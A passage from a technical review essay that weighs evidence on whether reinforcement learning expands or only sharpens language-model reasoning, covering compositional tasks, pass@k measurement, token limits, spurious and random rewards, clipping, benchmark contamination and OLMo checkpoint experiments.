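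Other runs support the condition that a model needs both skills before RL. Models that had learned only the memory skill, or only the passage skill, gained much less. Models fine-tuned on a small share of the combined questions also gained much less, even though they were as accurate before RL as the model with both skills. The gain from RL therefore depends on more than how often a model already succeeds.

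The claim that the combined skill was absent before RL is harder to accept. The model with separate skills already answered 24% to 35% of combined questions at the first attempt, and training on just 50 combined questions, whether by RL or by fine-tuning, improved it significantly. Training seems to have made an unreliable skill reliable rather than created a new one. The gap at 512 attempts shows that the model could answer more questions after RL, but not that the starting model couldn't combine the two kinds of fact.

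Training on separate skills does not seem to be enough to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that RL on two separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models usually failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of combined problems in training, and their own model trained on single functions failed in the same way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while training on separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* finds that, on string tasks like Yuan and colleagues', RL on nested problems taught the single functions as well as direct training did.

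*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a further condition for RL to work on chained calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. RL on chains of three to five parts worked well if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. Otherwise it brought no improvement, although the model could do each part. The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues, whose model had no such examples. But their model could already solve many Level 2 problems given enough attempts, and they began RL at that level, so it had successes to learn from. A model starting on longer chains might never get any.

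### Predicting the outcome from the starting model

Qu tried to predict the effect of RL by measuring how often the starting model produces complete solutions and how reliably it carries out each component skill. If both are high, RL should mainly make the existing solutions more frequent. If only the skills are reliable, the model has trouble combining them, and RL may or may not fix that. If both are low, the model probably needs other training first.

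To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 27451 gives 74512 and then 04512. Each test problem required two to four operations, including both F and G. The reward required every intermediate string to be correct, not just the final answer.

Qu fine-tuned three small models in several ways and then trained each with the same RL. The table shows the percentage of 150 held-out problems solved within 64 attempts, before and after RL.

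| Fine-tuning before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

After separate training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but RL taught only Gemma to combine them. Gemma was the exception because, before RL, it had already solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were enough for RL to raise its score on the held-out problems from 0 to 50%. RL would seem to have created the ability from nothing if we looked only at the held-out test.

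The frequency of complete solutions predicted the results better than the component skills did. The models in the table's second row almost always failed G on its own but sometimes used it correctly in combined problems. RL improved these models substantially. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that measuring component skills improves the prediction. Cheng and colleagues' comparison of models with equal starting accuracy is better evidence that it might.

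The string problems specify which functions to apply and in what order, and the biography questions spell out the chain of relations, but in real mathematics finding the steps is often the hard part. In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025), which Qu discusses, Qin and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out. RL mostly made models better at carrying out solutions to problems they already knew how to approach. On less familiar problems, they planned poorly and so hit what Qin and colleagues call a "coverage wall". RL may therefore teach a model to execute combinations more readily than to find them.

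### Whether a combination is new

A combination of familiar steps can be new in the sense that it solves new problems. Yuan and colleagues' Level 5 results meet that standard at 1,024 attempts, and Gemma's results meet it at 64, so the correct responses to those problems are also new.

It is harder to say whether the network acquired a new procedure. Llama's pretraining data presumably included a lot of code with nested functions. RL might have built a way of evaluating nested functions, or connected an existing one to the functions the model had just memorized. Both would produce the same answers and the same change in errors, so telling them apart requires evidence from inside the network, such as steering experiments, which alter its internal activity directly.

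A model evaluating a nested function follows a prescribed sequence of steps and has no alternatives to compare, so it isn't searching. Evidence about new search has to come from tasks in which the model proposes possible solutions and decides which to pursue.

### Building search within one response

Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University argue in a blog post that outcome-based RL can build this kind of search. They accept that it often only sharpens what the base model already does, especially when training uses short responses, a narrow set of problems and all-or-nothing rewards. In their earlier work, such training rarely solved problems that the starting model could not solve even with many attempts. But they expect a different result when a model can use a long response to propose an answer, check it and try again.

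This depends on the model being better at checking answers than at finding them. In Countdown, for example, checking a proposed equation takes a little arithmetic, while finding one can mean trying many combinations. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the benefit with a simple model in which attempts are independent and checking is always right. If each attempt succeeds 20% of the time, ten attempts raise the chance of success to 89%. If the language model can't tell right answers from wrong ones and picks one of the ten at random, the chance is still 20%.

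RL can lengthen the search by penalizing wrong answers. When a response fails, the update lowers the probability of its tokens, including the token that ended it. Some of that probability can move to tokens that continue the response, perhaps with "Wait" and another check. If the longer response reaches the right answer, RL reinforces it.

Setlur and colleagues tested this by removing the part of the GRPO update that lowers the probability of wrong responses. Without it, the number of attempts per response on Countdown stopped growing, and accuracy was lower than with ordinary GRPO. Ordinary GRPO also tried more distinct equations during training, so its additional attempts were not all repeats.

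The researchers also compared Countdown with multiplication, which Llama-3.2-3B was poor at checking. On Countdown, the model's responses with more rounds of checking were more often correct even before RL. Its responses became longer during RL, and the trained model kept improving when allowed 8 to 16 times as many tokens as in training. On multiplication, both effects were weak. But when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on another model's multiplication solutions, which included checks, RL lengthened its responses and extra tokens helped. RL therefore led the model to propose and check more answers when it could already check, but did little to create the ability to check.

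In a larger test, Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, already a capable reasoning model, on mathematics problems. They started with easy problems and a limit of 8,000 tokens, then moved to harder ones with a limit of 16,000. The trained model kept improving when allowed 32,000 tokens at test time, whereas several other open models gained almost nothing beyond 16,000.

| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 32 attempts |
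|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Before this training | 35.5% | 52.4% | 65.2% |
| | After | 43.8% | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| HMMT 2025 | Before this training | 22.2% | 39.5% | 54.9% |
| | After | 24.7% | 44.1% | 56.1% |

Setlur and colleagues take the higher scores at 32 attempts as a sign that training did more than sharpen what the base model already does. That reading is generous, because the trained model's lead on AIME shrank from 8.3 points to 2.0, which is less than one problem out of 30. Yue and colleagues often had to draw more than 32 samples before the base model overtook the trained one, so 32 attempts are too few to rule out the same result here.

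The simple model also predicts a shrinking lead. If the ten attempts inside one long response are independent, they have the same chance of success as ten separate short responses with a perfect checker. The trained model does its own retrying and checking, which is useful when there is no answer key. But a base model sampled often enough would solve the same problems.

The long responses can still be new. Suppose a base model tries again with probability 0.3 after each failed attempt, and RL raises this to 0.95. If every attempt fails, the chance that the model makes at least ten rises from about 1 in 50,000 to 63%. Training would then have produced a long search that the base model almost never carried out, mainly by changing when the model stops.

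For one long response to solve problems that separate short responses can't, its later attempts would have to use earlier ones, for example by ruling out a whole class of equations after one fails. More attempts, more distinct equations and better results with extra tokens all fit this explanation, but simple retrying could also produce them. A direct test would compare one long response with many short ones using the same total number of tokens, and check whether later attempts in the long response succeed more often than fresh attempts at the same problem.

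## Whether repeated sampling measures what a model can do

The crossover, in which base models overtake their RL-trained versions as the number of attempts grows, is the main evidence that RL only sharpens what the base model already does. It supports that conclusion only if solving a problem once in a thousand attempts shows that a model can solve it. There are several reasons to doubt that it does, and some also weaken the evidence that RL expands what a model can do.

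### Right answers from wrong reasoning

On mathematics problems, pass@k checks only the final answer, so a model that guessed AIME answers at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a problem right within 1,024 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that pass@k overstates what base models can do because they often reach correct answers through faulty or incomplete reasoning.

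CoT-Pass@K is estimated with the usual pass@k formula, but it counts a response only if both its chain of thought (the written reasoning) and its answer are correct. Suppose a model gives 20 correct answers in 1,000 responses, but only two of those 20 have correct reasoning. Its pass@100 is about 0.88, and its CoT-Pass@100 is about 0.19.

Wen and colleagues compared DAPO-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. They had too many responses to read by hand, so they used an 8B model distilled from a version of DeepSeek-R1 to judge each one several times. They tried accepting the reasoning when at least one verdict, a majority, or all of them were favourable. The base model caught up with the trained one on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every K up to 1,024. The lead was much less apparent on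 MATH500 and AMC 2023, where the base model found sound solutions within a few attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

The judge's mistakes could bias the result in either direction. If it wrongly approved flawed reasoning 2% of the time, a model with 100 lucky answers to a problem would have an 87% chance of getting at least one accepted. Such errors favour the model with more lucky answers, presumably the base model, so they are unlikely to explain the trained model's lead. Wrongful rejections might explain it. A base model with one or two sound solutions in 1,024 attempts gets no credit if the judge rejects them, and a judge trained on R1's long, explicit reasoning may treat a terse solution as incomplete. Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts on the hardest problems by hand and considered the judge fairly reliable, but they list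 its use as a main limitation.

When Yue and colleagues read the rare successes, they found valid reasoning about as often for the base model as for the trained one. In a similar check on problems with images, both models gave valid reasoning on 7 of 8 problems. For AIME 2024, they removed problems that looked easy to guess, which were those the 7B base model got right occasionally, but less than 5% of the time, when prompted to answer without any reasoning. The crossover remained on the other 18 problems.

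Luck therefore cannot explain the whole crossover, especially since the crossover also appears in programming, where a guess hardly ever passes every test. But the hand checks don't refute Wen and colleagues. The AIME check covered 7B models and only six or seven problems per model, whereas the lead in CoT-Pass@K was measured on a 32B model with much stronger training. Luck may explain the crossover for that model on AIME but not elsewhere. People could test this by reading the 32B base model's correct answers to the problems where the judge rejected all of them.

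Wen and colleagues also offer a theorem about why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of responses use sound reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while unsound reasoning gives it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26. In a large group, GRPO then gives sound responses an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, so sound reasoning becomes more common. Still, about 31% of the rewarded responses in this example are unsound, and they get the same reward as the sound ones. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

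The theorem describes how sound reasoning becomes more common once a model produces some of it, which the sharpening view also predicts. The lead at K = 1,024 is harder to explain under that view. If the judge's assessments are correct, training produced sound solutions to some problems for which the base model had none.

### Tasks too long for the budget

Lucky answers make a base model look more capable than it is, but a fixed number of attempts can make it look less capable than it is when tasks are long. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, training raised the success rate of each step from 50% to 95%. The table applies the same change to shorter tasks under the same assumptions.

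| Steps in the task | Base model, one attempt | Base model, 1,024 attempts | Trained model, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1% | nearly 100% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 63% | 60% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 3% | 46% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 36% |

The training is identical in every row, but a researcher who tested five-step problems would conclude that the base model could already solve them, while one who tested 20-step problems would report that training had greatly expanded what the model can solve. Yue and colleagues print two AIME solutions by the 7B base model, each about 1,000 tokens long. A crossover on problems with solutions that short is weak evidence about tasks that take an agent hours.

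Sharpening the steps can therefore let a model complete longer tasks, but it doesn't supply a step that the base model never or almost never takes. If the base model gets one of the 20 steps right only once in a million tries, and training raises just the other 19 to 95%, the trained model will complete the task about four times in ten million. To tell the two cases apart, researchers could give the base model the first part of a correct solution and measure how often it continues correctly. If it does so reasonably often at every point, training only needed to make the steps more reliable. If it almost never does so at some point, training also had to add the step that comes next.

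### What a network can emit and what it can compute

Even unlimited sampling would not settle what a model can do. If a network has learned to play chess by writing out moves, the softmax still gives every illegal move a tiny probability, so with enough sampling the network will write one. It would be odd to call illegal moves part of how it plays, because the algorithm it has learned for choosing moves does not lead to them.

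This distinction allows a more interesting version of the sharpening view, in which pretraining builds the algorithm and RL changes how the model uses it but not what it can compute. On this version, successes within a moderate number of samples, k, show what the algorithm can do, but at some astronomically large k the model produces correct solutions only by chance.

Pass@k cannot establish this stronger claim, because it scores only the model's outputs. A base model might score higher at large k just because its responses are more varied, even if the trained model has learned a better algorithm. The starting algorithm also doesn't obviously limit what training can reach. If an unusual response earns a reward, training makes similar responses more likely, and later rollouts can build on them. After many rounds, the model could be doing something its original algorithm would never have done.

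With the number of samples researchers actually draw, chance successes are a problem mainly when only the final answer is checked. A model can easily guess a three-digit number. But if a sound solution required 20 tokens that the learned algorithm would never produce, and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sampled anyway, the chance of getting all 20 would be 1 in 10⁸⁰. A sound solution that appears within 1,024 attempts therefore almost certainly came from the algorithm, which is another reason to check the reasoning as well as the answer.

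### Finishing, reliability and reach

A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, however good its reasoning was. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) measured how much of RL's benefit comes from avoiding such cutoffs by comparing 20 released RL models, from 1.5B to 32B parameters, with the models they started from. All the starting models already wrote long reasoning before answering, in many cases because their developers had distilled them from R1, so they are not base models in the sense used here.

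Yang starts from a simple identity:

pass@1 = share of responses that finish × share of finished responses that are correct

Suppose the starting model finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right, for a score of 30%. After RL, it finishes 90% and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. Yang attributes (0.9 − 0.6) × 0.6, or 18 points, of the gain to finishing more responses and 0.6 × (0.6 − 0.5), or 6 points, to reliability. This division is partly a convention, since taking the two changes in the other order would give 15 and 9 points.

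The third part, reach, starts with the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight responses and got every one wrong. Yang then subtracts the starting model's score on problems where the trained model finished all eight responses and got every one wrong. Yang does this because eight failures can be bad luck. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will miss it eight times in a row 43% of the time.

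These are the average changes on 300 physics problems, in percentage points of pass@1, at the token limit that each developer had used in training:

| Trained models | Finishing | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 whose starting models often ran out of tokens | +7.8 | +0.2 |
| 16 whose starting models nearly always finished | +0.2 | +3.2 |
| All 20 | +1.7 | +2.6 |

Reach averaged only 0.3 points, and no model exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four test sets, two in physics and two in mathematics.

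At tighter limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change in score. Giving the starting models more tokens often produced the same benefit as RL. Yang selected problems on which RL had improved both finishing and accuracy at 4,000 tokens. The RL models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when given 64,000 tokens. On problems selected the same way at 8,000 tokens, more tokens raised the starting models' score from 38% to 59%, below the RL models' 65%.

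Finishing rates would also help in reading the curriculum study, where a tight token limit may explain some of the very low starting scores.

Net reach can hide real gains when a model loses as many problems as it gains, so the individual cases matter. Yang examined 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem. For 121 of these, Yang drew 56 more responses per case from the starting model, which solved 87 of the 121. After further sampling and reading the responses, Yang confirmed five of the 144 as cases where the starting model had got the physics substantively wrong every time. Two of the five were solved by the second version of ProRL, the model from the unusually long training run.

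ProRL is also the model most affected by how Yang defines reach. A problem counts towards reach only if the starting model finished all eight responses, and ProRL's starting model often ran out of tokens. If Yang also counted problems that the starting model never solved but for which it left some responses unfinished, ProRL's reach would rise to 6.7 points. The test sets contain no puzzles like the three on which ProRL kept its lead at the largest budget, so the study does not contradict ProRL's strongest results.

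Yang also examined 57 problems that a starting model never got right but sometimes left unfinished. For each problem, a language model identified the step that decided the trained model's success and looked for it in the starting model's responses. It found the step for 56 of the 57 problems. This comes close to testing whether training supplied a missing step, though no human checked the language model's findings.

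A model can write a step without being able to use it. Another check looked at problems that the starting model solved in one to four of its eight attempts. Of the 26 decisive steps, 17 also appeared in that model's wrong responses, which failed to carry them through. Yang calls the resulting gains changed behaviour, not new knowledge. But learning to carry a step through could still involve a new procedure, just as a model that knows two functions may still have to learn to nest them.

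### How much thirty problems can show

AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. If we treat these problems as a sample from a larger set of similar problems, a score of 20 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 81%. Drawing a thousand responses to each problem measures the model's performance on those 30 more precisely but provides little more information about its performance on other problems.

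Comparing two models on the same problems is more informative, because only the problems on which they differ count. Yue and colleagues' lists show eight losses and one gain. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. The AIME problems alone show four losses and no gains, a split that would happen 12.5% of the time under the same assumption. Wu and colleagues' much larger counts for ProRL are far too uneven to be due to chance.

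Detecting small effects requires a large set of problems. Suppose training makes 2% of problems newly solvable and another 4% no longer solvable. With 500 problems, we would expect about ten gains and 20 losses, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in ten. With 1,000 problems, we would expect about 20 gains and 40 losses, and chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 70.

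The number of responses matters most at the largest values of k on a pass@k curve, where the crossover often appears. Yue and colleagues drew exactly as many responses as their largest k, so each problem's estimated pass@k there is either 0 or 1. A problem that a model solves once in 1,024 attempts on average has a true pass@1024 of about 0.63, but an estimate from 1,024 responses has a standard error of 0.48. Drawing 4,096 responses and applying the usual estimator would reduce the standard error to about 0.20.

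Some researchers have run into the sample-size problem in their own work. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions an evaluation whose ordering changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. Verma is not an opponent of the sharpening view, since the book has a chapter titled "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand".

### What a fair comparison has to fix

Both models need a token limit high enough to let them finish their responses, and at least as high as the one used in training. Three of Yang's RL models scored below their starting models on physics when limited to 16,000 tokens, but not at their own longer limits. Researchers should also publish how often each model finishes and how many tokens it generates in total. If a trained model writes 8,000 tokens per response and its base model writes 1,000, then 128 attempts by the trained model use as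 many tokens as 1,024 by the base model.

Researchers should choose the temperature for each model and each value of k, using problems separate from the test problems. Yue and colleagues found that their base model got worse above a temperature of 1.0, while the trained model was fairly stable, so using the same high temperature for both would have favoured the trained model.

Giving both models the same prompt can also put the base model at a disadvantage. Without worked examples, the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical responses. This makes a crossover more convincing, since the base model overtook the trained one despite the handicap, but it makes an apparent expansion less convincing. The answer checker can introduce a similar bias. Yang's 32B model repeatedly solved nine physics problems that its starting model always missed, but on six of them the two models' answers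 differed only in form.

The test should use hundreds of problems, some requiring many steps, and all newer than the base model's training data so that it cannot have memorized the answers. Researchers should fix the largest k before seeing any results, because otherwise they could stop at a value that supports their view. They should then draw several times that many responses, check the reasoning behind rare successes, and list which problems each model gained and lost.

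## What gains from random rewards and single examples show

In outcome-based RL, the reward depends on whether a response reached the right answer. Researchers can test how much this information matters by removing it, for example by rewarding responses at random. They call a reward spurious when it carries little or no information about correctness. If spurious rewards improve a model almost as much as correct ones, much of the improvement must come from something other than learning which answers are right.

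Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) found this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in mathematics. They trained it with GRPO and no KL penalty, changing only the reward between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 and used Python code in its answers to 325 of the 500 problems. The table shows its gains after 300 training steps and its use of code after 150.

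| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points | Answers using code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | its answer is right | +29.1 | 237 |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the base model's most common one | +27.1 | 362 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a wrong one that the base model often gives | +24.1 | 430 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 | 410 |
| Format | it puts something in the answer box | +13.8 | 466 |

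The coin toss result is the most surprising. GRPO compares each reward with the group average, so if six of eight responses are correct and a coin decides the rewards, training is as likely to push a correct response down as up. The fact that most of the rewarded responses may happen to be correct therefore doesn't explain the gain.

The probability of a random reward also made little difference. Rewarding responses with a probability of 70%, 50%, 30% or even 0.1% eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. At 0.1%, nearly all groups of responses contain no reward and so contribute nothing to training.

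Other models responded differently. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only with correct or majority-vote rewards. Spurious rewards barely changed either model's performance or made it worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models gained from incorrect rewards but not reliably from random ones. Any explanation of these gains has to account for how much they depend on the starting model.

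### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to an unusual behavior of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In its solutions, the model often writes a Python program and then writes the program's output itself, without running the code. When asked for the distance between two points, for example, it wrote a short program, gave the output as 10.816653826391969 and correctly answered 3√13.

Before training, the model was right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it did not. (The paper also gives 29% and 35% for answers without code, but only 28% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers that used code from 65% to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the gain from random rewards.

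Shao and colleagues got a similar effect without any training by prompting the model to begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, so writing code helps only a model that does it well.

They also tried withholding rewards from responses that used Python. Format rewards then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as one would expect if the gain came from code. But rewarding incorrect answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500, though less of it on harder tests. The model's tendency to repeat itself may explain some of the remaining gain, since rewarding it only for avoiding obvious repetition also improved its mathematics.

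These results fit the sharpening view well. Before training, the model already wrote code and solved more problems when it did, and training made it write code more often.

### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept the reward informative but trained on only one problem. In the problem, the pressure of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area and to the cube of the wind speed. A wind of 8 miles per hour puts 4 pounds of pressure on 2 square feet, and the model has to find the speed that puts 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7 miles per hour, although the answer key gave 12.8.

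Training on a single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 36.0% to 73.6% on MATH-500, which matched training on a set of about 1,200 problems. Most of the gain came from answering in the expected format, but Wang and colleagues estimate that 8.6 points did not, which is still a large improvement from one problem.

They also found that the part of the training objective that uses the rewards produced most of the improvement. Adding a bonus for higher entropy, which encourages more varied responses, helped further.

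The model solved the training problem almost every time before step 100, but its test scores kept rising. The few remaining failures help explain this, because the model can still learn from them. If it succeeds 99% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 responses still contain a wrong one. When a group has only one wrong response, GRPO gives that response an advantage of −3.87, which strongly discourages it. Training can therefore keep reducing careless arithmetic or unfinished answers long after the model has learned to solve the problem.

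Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 26.0 points, but most models outside the Qwen family gained nothing. Their test may have understated the method's gains, because they used the same problem for every model and left out the entropy bonus. Their version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.8% on MATH-500, compared with 71.2% for the version Wang and colleagues released.

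A single problem can't teach a model the mathematics it needs to solve hundreds of others, so the model must already have known most of it. But the experiment doesn't show that correctness is irrelevant, because the reward still distinguished correct attempts from incorrect ones thousands of times.

### Clipping and entropy

With random rewards, the average advantage is zero for every response, so a simple policy-gradient update should not push the model in any particular direction on average. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping introduces a bias. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, the upper clipping limit here, a positive advantage can no longer raise it, but a negative one can still lower it. The reverse happens at the lower limit.

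"Spurious Rewards" suggests that clipping favours tokens that were already likely. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to cross the upper limit, and a probability can't exceed 1, so the limit never restricts it. A token with a probability of 0.02 crosses the limit at 0.024. Over many updates, the model may therefore concentrate on what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes code.

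To test this, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. Random rewards improved the model consistently with clipping, but brought no meaningful improvement on average without it. This is good evidence that clipping matters in their setup, though two of the three methods also cut the number of updates to an eighth. When they simply switched clipping off, results varied widely and some runs still reached high accuracy. They called the explanation a conjecture in 2025, but they present it as established in the abstract they revised in February 2026.

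Later work suggests that clipping is not the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found tokens outside the clipping limits in only about 0.24% of training steps across their main experiments. They found no such tokens in an earlier set of 55 runs, yet some runs still improved.

Another suggestion is that random rewards help by lowering entropy, which makes the model more confident in answers it already favours. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) links clipping to lower entropy, but according to Mao and colleagues' summary, it finds that performance can improve whether entropy falls or rises. It also warns that a model with low entropy can settle on poor solutions. The single-problem experiment also suggests that gains don't require lower entropy, since its entropy bonus helped by raising entropy.

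Mao and colleagues' mathematics suggests how a model could improve even when its updates have no preferred direction. They show that the typical size of a random update depends on how much the responses in a group differ. If all the responses are identical, the increases and decreases in their probability cancel exactly. A model trained on random rewards might therefore drift until its responses agree, and then mostly stay there. If it happens to settle on a good way of answering, its score jumps, but it could just as easily settle on a bad one. This would explain why some runs improve greatly while others collapse.

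### How low was the starting score?

A model can also seem to improve because its starting score was measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on RL for language models, including *Spurious Rewards* and the single-problem study. Most reported much lower starting scores than the official or standardized evaluations did. Some trained models scored below the starting model when the starting model was measured properly.

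Shao and colleagues' own tests show how easily this can happen. With different prompts, but no training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got these scores on MATH-500:

| Prompt | Accuracy | Answers the checker could read |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, used in the main experiments | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| A detailed prompt from another evaluation study | 61.6% | 93.1% |
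| The prompt used to train SimpleRL-Zoo | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| A paragraph of meaningless Latin filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The filler text raised the score by 19.4 points, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. The share of readable answers rose by 5.2 points, so a more readable format can account for only about 5 points of the gain. The rest presumably came from a change in how the model approached the problems.

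Random rewards added only about 2 points over the best of these prompts, and correct rewards added about 10. These figures are rough, because choosing the best of five prompts after seeing their scores inflates the untrained model's result. But they do show that a large gain over one prompt is weak evidence of new ability. The power-sampling results raise the same problem, because better sampling also improved base models without training.

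*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen's official chat template, which wraps each question in conversation markers, sharply lowered the base models' scores. Much of the apparent gain from RL came from adapting to the template, which is a change in behaviour, but few people would call it new reasoning.

### Contamination and recalled answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues think Qwen's gains come mainly from contamination, meaning that test problems leaked into its pretraining data. To check, they gave models the first 60% of each problem and measured how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

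| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen's figure was 2.0%. These results are very hard to explain without memorization.

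Spurious rewards also helped less on newer problems. On AIME 2024, random and incorrect rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, correct rewards did clearly better than all the others, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

To rule out memorized answers, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. Each is a long expression with random numbers and operations, such as a sum of fractions, squares and cubes. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, rewarding correct answers produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

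They report that correct rewards took the model past the starting model's performance ceiling in arithmetic. In their MATH-500 comparison, that ceiling was the starting model's pass@16. If they used the same standard for arithmetic, the result is weak evidence of capability expansion, because base models have often needed far more than 16 attempts to match RL-trained ones. But it is strong evidence that correct rewards can do something random ones can't.

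The arithmetic results do not prove that contamination explains the MATH-500 gains, because the two tests differ in other ways. Long calculations offer few choices of method, so a habit that helps with competition problems may not help with them. Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not have done by only recalling answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the same problems as a different story. It may have memorized ways of solving familiar types of problem as well as particular answers.

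*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for recalled answers inside the network, focusing on questions that the model got wrong before training with spurious rewards and right afterwards. Its interventions include activation patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see whether the answer changes. It concludes that middle layers retrieve memorized answers and later layers adapt to use them.

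The study's weak point is how it selects questions. It treats a question as leaked if the model's answer changed from wrong to right, but that change might also happen because the model used code or stopped repeating itself. The interventions can show that certain layers matter for an answer, but not that the model memorized it. According to Mao and colleagues, the study also found smaller gains on LiveMathBench and tentatively attributed them to format or unused ability, so its own explanation includes causes other than recall.

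Contamination also affects the crossover experiments, many of which used Qwen models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. A base model that has memorized an answer may produce it once in a few hundred attempts, which would look like an ability to solve the problem. But contamination probably doesn't explain the whole crossover, because base models also overtook their trained versions on Minerva, where the two Qwen models in the audit could reproduce almost none of the problems.

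### The OLMo checkpoints

Mao and colleagues studied how a model's response to RL changes during its earlier training on text. They used checkpoints, or saved copies, of OLMo-2, an open 7B model. Of these, 25 came from pretraining and 12 from mid-training, the late stage on selected data. They ran RL on each checkpoint 12 times, for 500 steps per run, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. Four runs used correct rewards, and eight used rewards decided by coin toss.

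They describe the results in terms of reachability, which is how well a model can do after a given amount of further training of a given kind. Formally,

reachability = max over allowed training methods of E[score after training]

E is the average over repeated runs that differ only in their random choices. It matters because the best run can be far from typical. The table gives percent accuracy on 200 held-out problems, with means calculated from the individual runs.

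| Checkpoint | Before RL | Correct, mean | Correct, best | Random, mean | Random, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 462 billion tokens | 3.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Pretraining, 839 billion | 3.5 | 31.1 | 55.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| End of pretraining, 3,896 billion | 2.5 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| Mid-training, first 5 billion | 13.5 | 99.4 | 100 | 40.3 | 77.5 |
| Mid-training, 13 billion | 19.0 | 99.4 | 100 | 7.3 | 20.0 |
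| Mid-training, 21 billion | 26.0 | 99.5 | 100 | 39.3 | 89.5 |
| Mid-training, 38 billion | 21.0 | 99.3 | 100 | 22.5 | 82.0 |
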